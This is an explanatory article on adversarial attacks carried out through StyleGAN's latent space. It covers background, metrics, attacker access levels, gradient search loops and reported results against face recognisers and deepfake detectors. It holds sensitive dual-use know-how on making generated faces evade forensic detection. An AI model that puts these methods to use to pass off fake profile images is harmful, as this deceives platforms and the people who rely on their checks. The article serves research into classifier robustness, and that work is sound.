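# Adversarial attacks in StyleGAN's latent space, with and without access to the classifier

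## Background: how StyleGAN makes an image and what an adversarial example is

StyleGAN is a neural network that generates images, best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. Karras, Laine and Aila at NVIDIA introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Attacks on image classifiers usually add faint noise to the pixels of a photograph. An attack in StyleGAN's latent space instead changes the internal numbers from which StyleGAN builds the picture, so each attempt is a complete new image, perhaps with different stubble, warmer light or a slightly turned head.

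### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN belongs to the generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, either a real photograph $x$ or a generated one, and outputs the probability that it is real. In the original version, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, both networks work on the same quantity, with $D$ pushing it up and $G$ pushing it down:

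$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real photographs a probability near 1, the second when it gives generated images a probability near 0. In theory the contest settles once the generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest. Adversarial examples are a separate matter, and the shared word is an accident.)

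StyleGAN does not take $z$ in at the first layer and pass it forward, as older generators do. It generates an image as follows.

1. The user draws a latent code $z$, 512 numbers from a normal distribution.
2. A *mapping network* of eight layers computes from $z$ a second vector of 512 numbers, the style vector $w$.
3. A *synthesis network* starts from a small array of constants, the same for every image, and works upwards through 18 layers. Each resolution from 4 x 4 to 1024 x 1024 pixels has two of them.
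4. At every layer, a learned linear step turns $w$ into one scale and one offset for each feature map. (A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position.)
5. Every layer also receives its own noise input, a grid of random numbers that the network weights and adds to the feature maps.
6. A last step converts the feature maps into red, green and blue values.

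The fourth step is where the control lies. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature map, with mean $\mu(x_i)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x_i)$, and $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$ are the scale and offset computed from $w$, the layer replaces $x_i$ with

$$y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

The fraction removes the scale and offset that the previous layer set, so each layer's style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it. This is why changes at different depths have different effects. Karras and colleagues showed this by generating two faces, A and B, and copying B's styles into only some of A's layers. When they copied the styles for the coarse layers (4 to 8 pixels, the first four of the 18), A took on B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. The middle layers (16 to 32 pixels) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were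 open. The ten fine layers (64 pixels and up) transferred mainly B's colour scheme and small-scale texture.

The noise inputs control still less, such as where a single hair falls or which pores show. When the same team redrew the noise 100 times and held everything else fixed, the pixels varied mainly in the hair, along silhouettes and in parts of the background, while identity and pose stayed the same. These inputs are attractive to an attacker because someone looking at a stranger's portrait doesn't know where the freckles should be.

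StyleGAN converts the 512 numbers in $z$ to $w$ because gaps in the training photographs can distort the space a generator works from. If the photographs include no long-haired men, for example, a generator that works directly from normally distributed numbers has to bend its space so that no draw produces that combination, which entangles hair length with sex. The mapping network can undo much of this bending because $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues measured the result by checking how cleanly a flat boundary divides the space for each of 40 facial attributes. A traditional generator's $z$ scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's $w$ scored 3.79, where lower is better. A straight move in $w$ is therefore more likely to change one thing about the face and leave the rest.

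Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2, a revised design, in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. They had traced the blobs in StyleGAN's images, which look like water droplets, to the normalisation in the formula above. StyleGAN2 instead rescales the weights of each convolution so that its output has the right spread on average. They also added a training penalty that pushes the generator to change the image by a fixed amount for a step of fixed size in $w$, wherever the step begins, which helps a search that proceeds by small steps.

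By 2026 diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise over many steps, had overtaken GANs as the leading image generators. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, still recommend GANs where single-pass speed and fine latent control matter most. For faces, *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) counts both GANs and diffusion models as mainstream generators.

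### W+, and how far the generator can stretch

In normal use all 18 layers receive the same $w$, but the architecture allows each layer to receive a different one. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) gave each layer its own vector and called the larger space W+. For a 1024-pixel image, a point in W+ has 18 x 512 = 9,216 numbers, which is 18 times as many as $w$ but far fewer than the roughly three million colour values in the image. A 256-pixel generator of the same design has 14 layers, so a point in its W+ has 7,168 numbers.

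W+ can represent images that the generator would never produce by itself, which is why Karras and colleagues kept to the ordinary $w$ in their StyleGAN2 paper. Abdal and colleagues had tried to find codes that reproduce given photographs, a task known as inversion. They could not get reasonable results with a single $w$, but with W+ a StyleGAN trained only on human faces also reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars, though somewhat less well. They started each search from the average face and measured how far the final code had moved from it, which was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats and 83 for cars. So the fact that an image came out of StyleGAN is fairly good evidence that it looks natural when its code lies near those that the mapping network produces, but weak evidence when an optimiser was free to change all 9,216 numbers in the code.

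### The norm bound and how a latent attack escapes it

Most work on adversarial examples defines them by distance. Given a classifier $F$ and an image $x$ that it gets right, the attacker looks for an $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad F(x') \neq F(x)$$

The first condition is the norm bound, which limits how much the image can change. The value of $p$ determines how to measure that change: $p = \infty$ gives the largest change to any single pixel value, $p = 2$ gives the straight-line distance over all pixel values, and $p = 0$ counts the values that changed. When $\epsilon$ is small, people cannot tell the two images apart, so the correct label for $x'$ must be the same as for $x$, and the researcher doesn't need to ask anyone what the new image shows.

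It also rules out many changes that no viewer would object to. If a small move in $w$ turns the head by three pixels in a generated portrait with dark hair against a bright wall, values along the edge of the hair can drop from 0.9 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change is then 0.8, far outside any bound in common use, even though the head has only turned slightly. Noise, on the other hand, can stay inside a looser bound and still look wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, ran pixel attacks with a limit of 0.3 for comparison with their latent attack, and the noise was plainly visible on the faces. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, write that a small norm is sufficient but not necessary for an adversarial image to get past human eyes. Their attack on StyleGAN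 limits how far the latent variables move from their starting values but sets no limit on the pixels.

The generator's training takes the place of the norm bound. The discriminator penalised images that did not resemble photographs, so latent codes close to the usual ones mostly produce plausible images. This isn't guaranteed, so a person has to check the images.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined the wider notion in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people and $o(x)$ the label that people would give $x$. An unrestricted adversarial example is any $x$ in $\mathcal{O}$ with $F(x) \neq o(x)$. The definition doesn't require an original image or a bound $\epsilon$, and it includes every norm-bounded adversarial example.

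Their experiment, with an earlier kind of GAN, shows how much the change of definition matters. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose mathematical certificate guaranteed that perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 5.8% of the images. They searched the GAN's latent space to make 1,000 images per digit that the classifier misread, then showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority's reading as the truth. The majority saw the intended digit in 88.8% of the images. For the digit 1 the share was only 57.3%, so people also failed to see a 1 in over four in ten of the images counted as successes. The certificate remained valid, as Song and colleagues noted, because it never covered images of this kind.

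*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a stricter standard for a proposed contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack would count only if the model confidently gave the other answer and all the human judges agreed on what the picture showed, since a model's answer to an ambiguous picture isn't clearly wrong.

### Two kinds of target classifier

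The target classifier is the model the attack is meant to fool. Some targets classify what an image shows, such as whose face it is, whether the person is smiling, or what object or scene is in view. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked three of these: a classifier of ten scene types, one with the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, and a gender classifier for faces. For such targets, human judges determine $o(x)$, and a latent move can invalidate the test by changing the correct answer along with the prediction. For example, if an attack on a gender classifier turns a woman's face into a man's, the classifier is correct to predict "man".

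Forensic classifiers tell generated images from real ones. Shamshad, Srivatsan and Nandakumar (2023), in *Evading Forensic Classifiers with Attribute-Conditioned Adversarial Faces*, trained six of them on 50,000 real faces and 50,000 from StyleGAN2, and each classified more than 90% of unseen test images correctly. These classifiers are easier to attack in one respect. Every image StyleGAN produces is generated, whatever the latent code, so the attacker can change the person's age, hair or entire identity without changing the correct label. The attacker only has to make the classifier label the image "real", though people are still needed to judge whether the face would pass as a photograph.

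### Attack success rate, AUC and LPIPS

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target classifier gets wrong in the way intended. Counting images that the classifier got wrong before the attack inflates this rate. If a forensic classifier already takes 30 of 1,000 generated faces for real, an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 3%, unless the researcher leaves those 30 out. Counting images that fail a human check also inflates the rate. In the digit experiment of Song and colleagues, the classifier misread every image by construction, so the success rate was 100% before the human check and 88.8% after it.

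A success rate also depends on where the classifier draws its line between "real" and "fake", whereas AUC (area under the curve) does not. If a forensic classifier scores each image for fakeness, AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. For example, if three real photographs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the fake scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

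Now an attack lowers the fakes' scores to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. The classifier ranks only two pairs correctly, and the AUC falls to 0.22. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing and means that the classifier ranks fakes as *more* real than photographs. A defender who knew of the attack could reverse the scores and do better than chance.

Both the success rate and the AUC are useful, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether moving the threshold would catch the fakes. Suppose a milder attack lowers the same fakes' scores to 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35. With the threshold at 0.5, all three pass as real, just as in the stronger attack. But the AUC is 0.67, and a defender who moved the threshold to 0.33 would catch all three without flagging any more photographs.

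LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two images look, with a score of 0 for identical images. Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), after finding that the internal activations of image networks match people's judgements of similarity much better than older formulas do. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the computation. LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and records the activations at several depths, five for the widely used VGG16. It weights each channel by a factor fitted to human judgements, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages over all positions and adds up the results for the different depths.

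LPIPS should penalize the turned head from the earlier example far less than a pixel norm would, which is why it is used for latent attacks. However, it needs an original image for comparison, and an unrestricted adversarial example may not have one. Even when there is an original, a large distance may just mean that the attack produced a different, perfectly natural person. A small distance shows that little changed, but the result can still look unnatural if the starting image already had a droplet artifact on its forehead.

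## Setting the goal and the attacker's access

Before searching for an image, someone testing a classifier has to decide which wrong answer the attack should produce and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Both decisions affect how hard the attack is, so success rates from two papers are comparable only if the goal and the attacker's knowledge are the same in both.

### Which wrong answer

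An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, so that $F(x') = t$. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, note that researchers can define "wrong" as different from the true label or as different from the classifier's earlier prediction. The two definitions agree for faint noise on a correctly classified photograph, but they can disagree for latent changes, because the correct label may change along with the prediction. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), which moves StyleGAN's style and noise variables, describes the untargeted goal as changing the original prediction, so an attack would meet that goal even if the new prediction were correct for the changed image.

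For a gender classifier with two outputs, the targeted and untargeted goals are the same. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, also attacked a classifier of 307 celebrities, where an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 306 wrong labels but a targeted attack needs a particular one. They chose the targeted goal because it is harder and its consequences are worse.

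Many face recognition systems convert each face to a vector, called an embedding, rather than a label. They declare a match if two embeddings are similar enough. An attacker can try to make a person's picture stop matching that person's other photographs (*dodging*) or start matching someone else's (*impersonation*). *StyleAT* (2026) uses dodging. Each step of its search changes the latent variables to reduce the similarity between the embeddings of the edited and original faces. This counts as an attack only if people still see the same person in the edited face.

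An attack on a forensic classifier usually aims to get a generated face labeled "real". Some forensic classifiers also name the generator, and for these, counting any wrong label as a success is too lenient. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked one of these classifiers and did not count an image as a success if it was merely attributed to the wrong generator. They also tried to get real photographs labeled "fake", which was harder. To get half of the photographs misclassified, they had to flip the lowest-order bit of just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for fakes. A latent attack can't meaningfully pursue the goal of making real photographs look fake, because it would first have to reproduce the photograph with StyleGAN, and the result would be a generated image, for which "fake" is the correct label.

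### When the face changes and the output doesn't

All of these attacks change the classifier's output while the correct answer stays the same. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead changed the image until its correct label was different, while keeping the classifier's output the same. The name comes from statistics, where a false positive is a Type I error and a false negative is a Type II error. If "same person" is the positive answer, dodging produces false negatives, whereas a stranger's face that still matches is a false positive.

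A Type I attack changes features that people use but that don't affect the classifier's output, whereas ordinary adversarial noise changes the output through features that people ignore. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions. Its error rate was below 1 in 10,000, but because it had only 90 hidden units, ten input directions had no effect on its output. Moving a point along those directions took it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output.

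To attack the face recogniser FaceNet, they searched StyleGAN's latent space for a code $z'$ that minimises

$$L(z') = k\,\|f(G(z')) - f(G(z))\|_2 + \max\{\varepsilon - \|z' - z\|_2^2,\; 0\}$$

where $f$ is FaceNet's embedding and $z$ the starting code. The first term penalises any change in the embedding. The second penalises staying near the start and disappears once the squared distance reaches $\varepsilon$, which they set to 0.35. The weight $k$ was 0.001. They showed six pairs of faces, each with a marked change in appearance, and FaceNet put the two faces in each pair between 0.63 and 1.05 apart. Its threshold is 1.242, so it counted every pair as one person. The search could not control the direction of the change, for instance from male to female.

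Six examples show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The paper reports a 69.8% success rate, judged by thirty annotators, but for a version that uses an autoencoder instead of StyleGAN. A bigger problem is that the formula measures only how far apart the two faces' codes are, not whether the faces look different. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (2020) attacked StyleGAN itself and produced pairs of style vectors that were far apart but gave similar faces, which face recognition still identified as one person. Anyone repeating the FaceNet attack therefore needs people to confirm that each pair shows two different people, because otherwise the match may be correct.

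Type I attacks are still worth testing for, since resistance to one kind of attack is little evidence of resistance to the other. After Tang and colleagues retrained FaceNet on images with adversarial noise, it handled at least 99.6% of such images correctly, but only 11% to 14% of the Type I examples from the autoencoder version. Retraining on Type I examples raised that share to 55%.

### What white-box access demands

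A latent attack involves two networks, the StyleGAN generator and the target classifier. StyleGAN's weights are public, so the attacker can normally run the generator and compute gradients through it. "White-box" and "black-box" therefore describe the attacker's access to the classifier.

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defences. To run a gradient search, an attacker needs to know only the classifier's architecture and weights, how the system prepares an image before classifying it, and the decision threshold. The architecture and weights let the attacker compute how the output responds to each pixel, and the threshold determines when to stop the search.

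A face recognition system finds, crops, aligns and resizes the face before the recognition network receives it, and this preparation is easy to overlook. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the recognition network fixed and varied the face detector. An attack called LowKey succeeded every time when the attack and the target system used the same detector. When the detectors differed, success depended heavily on the pair. Between OpenCV and MediaPipe, it was 95% in one direction and 22% in the other. The resizing method made little difference. Croft and colleagues tested only faint pixel noise, and latent changes may well suffer less, because a changed jawline is still there after a different crop. The drop from 100% to 22% therefore shows that preprocessing can matter, but it doesn't estimate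 the effect on StyleGAN attacks. *StyleAT* includes the cropping and alignment in the computation, so that the gradients account for them.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Carlini and Farid set theirs so that the classifier flagged 5% of real images, which they considered high given how rare synthetic images are. If one portrait in 1,000 is generated, a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 genuine portraits for every fake. A real platform would probably set a stricter threshold for calling an image fake, so it would miss more fakes even without an attack.

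The developer has all of this information, and so does any auditor the developer gives the model to. If the weights are public, everyone has most of it. Other researchers had published two forensic classifiers, so Carlini and Farid could run white-box attacks on them. A social network or dating site might keep its classifier private, in which case a white-box test represents a worst case. NIST runs white-box tests mainly for this reason.

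### What is left without the weights

Attackers who lack the weights can be in quite different positions:

| Access | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | A confidence for every class | A service with few classes |
| Top-k scores | Confidences for the k likeliest classes | Clarifai's models, which return at most 200 classes, according to Suya and colleagues |
| Hard labels | Only the predicted class | A face check that answers "match" or "no match" |
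| Surrogate only | No answers from the target, but gradients from a similar classifier | A private detector whose general type the attacker knows |
| Nothing | Neither answers nor a similar classifier | A single submission with no reply |

Scores show an attacker whether a small change helped, even when the label stays the same. Scores alone can guide a search without gradients, such as the evolutionary search of a GAN's latent space in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025). *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that most real systems reveal neither gradients nor scores, and proposed attacks that use only the final decision.

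Existing attacks don't always make good use of extra information, though it should make them stronger. Suya and colleagues gave two pixel attacks the confidence of the top class and up to 100,000 queries per image. An attack that used only the label mostly did better than both. Only one attack in their survey was designed for top-k scores, although they consider access to these scores the most likely situation with a commercial service. A classifier may therefore withstand a top-k attack because the attack is poor.

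The term "black-box" can refer to different levels of knowledge and access. NIST's taxonomy uses it for attackers with minimal knowledge, with or without queries. Carlini and Farid use it for an attacker who knows the type of classifier but has no access to it. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls an attacker without any access "blind" and reserves "black-box" for one who can query. Even its blind attacker has labelled data from the same distribution as the target's training data, which helps considerably in building a surrogate. It is safer to judge a paper by what the attacker received from the target and what data the surrogate was trained on than by the label.

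The description should also include the number of queries. Na and colleagues put Clarifai's price at $0.001 per query, so the 20,000 queries they allowed Latent-HSJA, their label-only search, would cost $20 per image. Rate limits and the risk that somebody notices 20,000 near-identical portraits are probably greater obstacles than the price.

### The baseline: drawing another face

An attacker without the weights can skip the search altogether, draw a new latent code and submit the new face. Suppose the classifier catches a share $d$ of generated faces. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ faces passes is

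$$1 - d^{\,n}$$

and the attacker needs $1/(1-d)$ attempts on average. Carlini and Farid point out that a detector which catches 90% of fakes would on average let one through after ten uploads. The chance of success is 65% after 10 uploads and 90% after 22. If the detector catches 99%, the average rises to 100 uploads, and a 90% chance takes 230. A black-box attack that needs thousands of queries to get some face past either detector is worse than no attack method at all.

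Independence means that every new face has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to the earlier ones. This fails if the platform blocks an account after three rejected portraits. It also fails if the attacker submits small variations on one face, since a classifier that catches the first will probably catch the rest. The 90% detection rate also has to apply to the attacker's own generator. A detector could reach that figure by catching every StyleGAN face and 80% of the fakes from another generator, in which case redrawing with StyleGAN would never work. The attacker must also learn whether each upload passed, so redrawing is a hard-label attack. An attacker who can submit only one face and gets no reply has a 10% chance of passing.

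Whether redrawing is a fair comparison depends on what the attacker may submit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) separates attackers who must preserve the content of a given input from those who can submit anything that looks real to people. A fake profile needs only some plausible face, so redrawing works. If the attacker must keep a face already used on other accounts, redrawing doesn't help, and a better baseline would be small random changes to that face's latent code with the same number of queries.

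In a targeted attack, some identities are far easier to hit by chance than others. Na and colleagues fed random StyleGAN faces to their classifier of 307 celebrities and counted how many identities came up at least once. They found 183 after 1,000 queries and 305 after 80,000. If every identity were equally likely, 1,000 queries would have produced about 295. An attacker who is free to choose the target can therefore choose an easy one. With a generator trained on the same photo collection as the classifier, 1,000 queries produced 242 identities. Na and colleagues caution that these faces are not adversarial examples in themselves, because a face classified as a celebrity may resemble that celebrity. They suggest using the faces as starting points for a search.

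Real attackers also seem to prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and Farid likewise note that resizing or recompressing a generated image often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. A drop from 90% to 80% would halve the average number of uploads an attacker needs, from ten to five.

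### Testing without helping attackers

Carlini and Farid did not release their code, to make their attacks harder to reuse, "however marginally". The qualification is fair, because a competent programmer could rebuild the attacks from the objectives and optimisation steps in their paper. They published the findings because they thought a deployed detector that fails might be worse than none, since a fake profile picture that passes the check gains credibility.

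Na and colleagues faced a different risk because they tested a live commercial service, Clarifai. To avoid disrupting it, they got the company's permission beforehand to use its public interface for research within an agreed budget. They did release their code, which anyone can now adapt to another service that returns a label, with or without that service's permission.

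## Searching the latent space with the classifier's gradients

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can use its gradients to change the latent code so that the next face is more likely to pass, instead of drawing new faces until one does. In the published attacks on StyleGAN, a few such changes are usually enough. These attacks all run the same loop, but they differ in which of the generator's inputs they change and how they keep the image natural.

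### The search loop

1. Draw a latent code $z$ and generate the image $x = G(z)$.
2. Run the classifier on $x$ and compute a loss $J$, a number that is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. If a forensic classifier outputs a probability $p$ of "fake", the usual loss is $-\log(1-p)$.
3. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to $z$.
4. Move $z$ a small step against the gradient.
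5. Generate the new image. Stop if the classifier gives the wanted answer, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The third step uses the chain rule:

$$\nabla_z J = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\top} \nabla_x J$$

The factor $\nabla_x J$ is the change in the loss per unit change in each pixel value. A pixel attack needs only this gradient, but a latent attack also needs $\partial G/\partial z$, the change in each pixel value per unit change in each latent number. For a 1024 × 1024 color image, this matrix would have about three million rows and 512 columns, but the software never constructs it in full. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train neural networks, passes the pixel gradient back through the generator layer by layer. The attack changes only $z$ and keeps the weights of both networks fixed.

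Many of the attacks use only the sign of the gradient:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z J)$$

Each latent number then moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whatever the size of its gradient, so after $n$ steps no number has moved by more than $n\epsilon$.

### A worked example with three pixels

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The generator turns two latent numbers into an image of three pixels:

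$$x = Az, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the image is $(z_1,\; z_1 + z_2,\; 2z_2)$. The forensic classifier computes a score, called a logit, of $2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1$ and converts it to a probability of "fake" with the function $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$. A positive logit means "fake".

The gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels is $(2, 1, -1)$. Raising $z_1$ raises the first two pixels equally, so its gradient is $2 + 1 = 3$. Raising $z_2$ raises the second pixel and raises the third twice as fast, which gives $1 - 2 = -1$. To lower the logit, the attacker lowers $z_1$ and raises $z_2$, here in sign steps of 0.4:

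| | $z$ | Image | Logit | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| After step 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 1, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| After step 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 1, 1.6) | −1.2 | 0.23 |

The third pixel has moved by 1.6. A pixel attack could have fooled this classifier with a much smaller change. Shifting each pixel by 0.6 gives the image (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), a logit of −0.4 and a probability of 0.40. But in every image this generator can make, the second pixel equals the first plus half the third, so a latent attack can't break this rule. The pixel attack does break it, because its second pixel is 0.4 instead of $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. In a real portrait, the corresponding rules include the smoothness of skin and the way a shadow follows the nose.

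Each step lowered the logit by $0.4 \times (3 + 1) = 1.6$, the step size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Song and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why latent attacks work. With 512 latent numbers and an average absolute gradient of 1, a step of 0.004 would lower the logit by about 2. Many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a different answer. Real networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so the loop recomputes the gradient after each step.

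### From handwritten digits to StyleGAN

For their attack, Song and colleagues used an AC-GAN, a generator $g(z, y)$ that takes a class label $y$ as well as a latent code and trains together with an auxiliary classifier $c$. They wanted an image that shows class $y_s$ to people but that the target classifier $f$ assigns to class $y_t$. Starting from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ numbers, they minimised

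$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\} \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second lets each latent value change by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty and penalizes only the excess. It is mainly there to keep the images varied, because without it the search might end at the same image for each class wherever it began. The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier's prediction at $y_s$, assuming that the two classifiers make different mistakes.

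The search stopped after a maximum of 100 to 500 steps, depending on the data. If it failed, the program drew a new $z^0$ and started again. Song and colleagues attacked three classifiers that had been trained on pixel attacks as a defence. The table compares the results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard pixel attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a norm bound. For the latent attacks, an image counted only if most human judges still saw the intended class.

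| Classifier | PGD | Latent search | Latent search plus faint pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Gender from faces | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because PGD could aim for any wrong label, which is easier, but had to stay within a small norm bound. When Song and colleagues loosened the bound to 0.31 against a certified digit classifier, PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time, about as often as the latent search, but the noise became obvious. Shown an attacked digit next to a real one, people picked out the PGD image 92.9% of the time and the latent image 76.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the latent images were harder to spot, but people still did much better than chance.

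The attack depends on the classifier making a mistake before the generator does. If the generated image changes from a 3 to an 8 first, "8" is the correct label. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier will usually be less stable because it turns many pixels into a few scores, while the generator turns a few numbers into many pixels. For random linear maps, they prove an upper limit on how far a small change to the inputs can move the average output, and this limit is higher for maps with many inputs and few outputs. Trained networks aren't random maps, and a high upper limit doesn't guarantee a large change, so the proof only makes the claim plausible. People often failed to recognise the 1s in their own experiments, which shows that the generator can fail first. For handwritten digits they had also set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so the distance penalty was the search's only check that a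 1 still looked like a 1.

Poursaeed and colleagues moved the search to StyleGAN a year later. They objected that a small change in an AC-GAN's $z$ can change the whole image, and that requiring two classifiers to disagree lowers its quality. In StyleGAN they could change inputs with narrower effects: the scales and offsets $y$ that each layer computes from $w$, and the noise $\eta$ that each layer adds. They updated either or both with sign steps:

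$$y \leftarrow y - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_y J), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\eta J)$$

The step size was 0.004 or 0.005 for styles and 0.1 or 0.2 for noise. In a targeted attack, $J$ is the classifier's loss for the chosen label. An untargeted attack could simply increase the loss for the original prediction, but targeting the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability worked better.

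An untargeted attack usually took 2 to 10 updates and a targeted one 3 to 15. The averages below are for 1,000 randomly selected images. The first two columns are for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects.

| Inputs changed | LSUN, targeted | LSUN, untargeted | Gender from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 9.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Noise | 4.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

The classifiers' accuracy fell from 88.9% on LSUN and 95.7% on faces to 0.0% on the attacked images. Because the search continues until the classifier makes a mistake, the small number of updates it needed is better evidence of how fragile the classifiers were than the 0.0% accuracy.

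The same kind of search also worked on models that label every pixel of a scene, but it required a different generator, SPADE, which draws a scene from a map of what belongs where. Ten updates reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels from 67.9% to 2.7%. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a certified ImageNet classifier, whose guarantee covers pixel changes up to a fixed straight-line distance. Its accuracy was 63.1% on unaltered images, 37.8% on images with altered noise and 21.7% on images with altered styles. Altered styles typically move the pixels further, which may explain why they reduced accuracy more.

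To attack a particular photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues first searched for styles and noise that reproduce it and then started the attack from them. For faces, the result closely resembles the photograph.

### Which inputs to change

Changing the noise took fewer updates than changing the styles, but Poursaeed and colleagues caution that the different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult. Which changes to the image are acceptable is a better basis for choosing between them. Changing the noise had subtle effects, while changing the styles altered colours and poses and even added or removed objects. When they changed both together, the effect of the styles dominated. Restricting the search to six of the 18 layers gave some control, as the first six produced large changes and the last six produced fine ones.

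Style changes can undermine an attack on a gender classifier by changing the apparent gender of the face. In some of the successful examples, men lost their beards or women's faces became more masculine. The search favors any change that lowers the loss, and the most direct way to get the label "man" may be to make the face look like a man's.

An attack on a forensic classifier doesn't have this problem, since the face is still generated whatever it looks like. Li and colleagues trained two standard networks, EfficientNet-B3 and Xception, to tell StyleGAN faces from photographs, and then attacked 5,000 generated faces. Whether they changed $z$, the noise inputs or both, accuracy fell to 0%, from 97% for EfficientNet and 93% for Xception. They chose $z$ over the style vectors to leave StyleGAN's architecture intact. A practical benefit is that any $z$ goes through the mapping network and all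 layers still receive the same $w$.

Most of the attacked faces fooled the detector after one or two steps, although Li and colleagues continued to ten to see how the image would change. Each step in $z$ was 0.004, so two steps move no latent number by more than 0.008, whereas two random draws of $z$ differ by about 1.1 per number on average. The attacked face is therefore practically the same as the original. A detector can label nearly every StyleGAN face correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to almost all of them.

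Li and colleagues also ran pixel attacks, but one of these comparisons is unfair. PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 0.3 reduced accuracy only to 60% and 63%, but that limit applies to the whole image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, it allows a change of about 0.0006 per value, less than a sixth of one brightness level. With a limit of 0.3 on each pixel value instead, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% and 5%. The latent attack's advantage was in how the images looked. Its average LPIPS distance from the original faces was 0.123, compared with 1.084 for PGD and 0.507 for FGSM, a pixel attack that takes a single sign step. However, FGSM had a smaller mean squared pixel error than the latent attack (0.004 versus 0.009).

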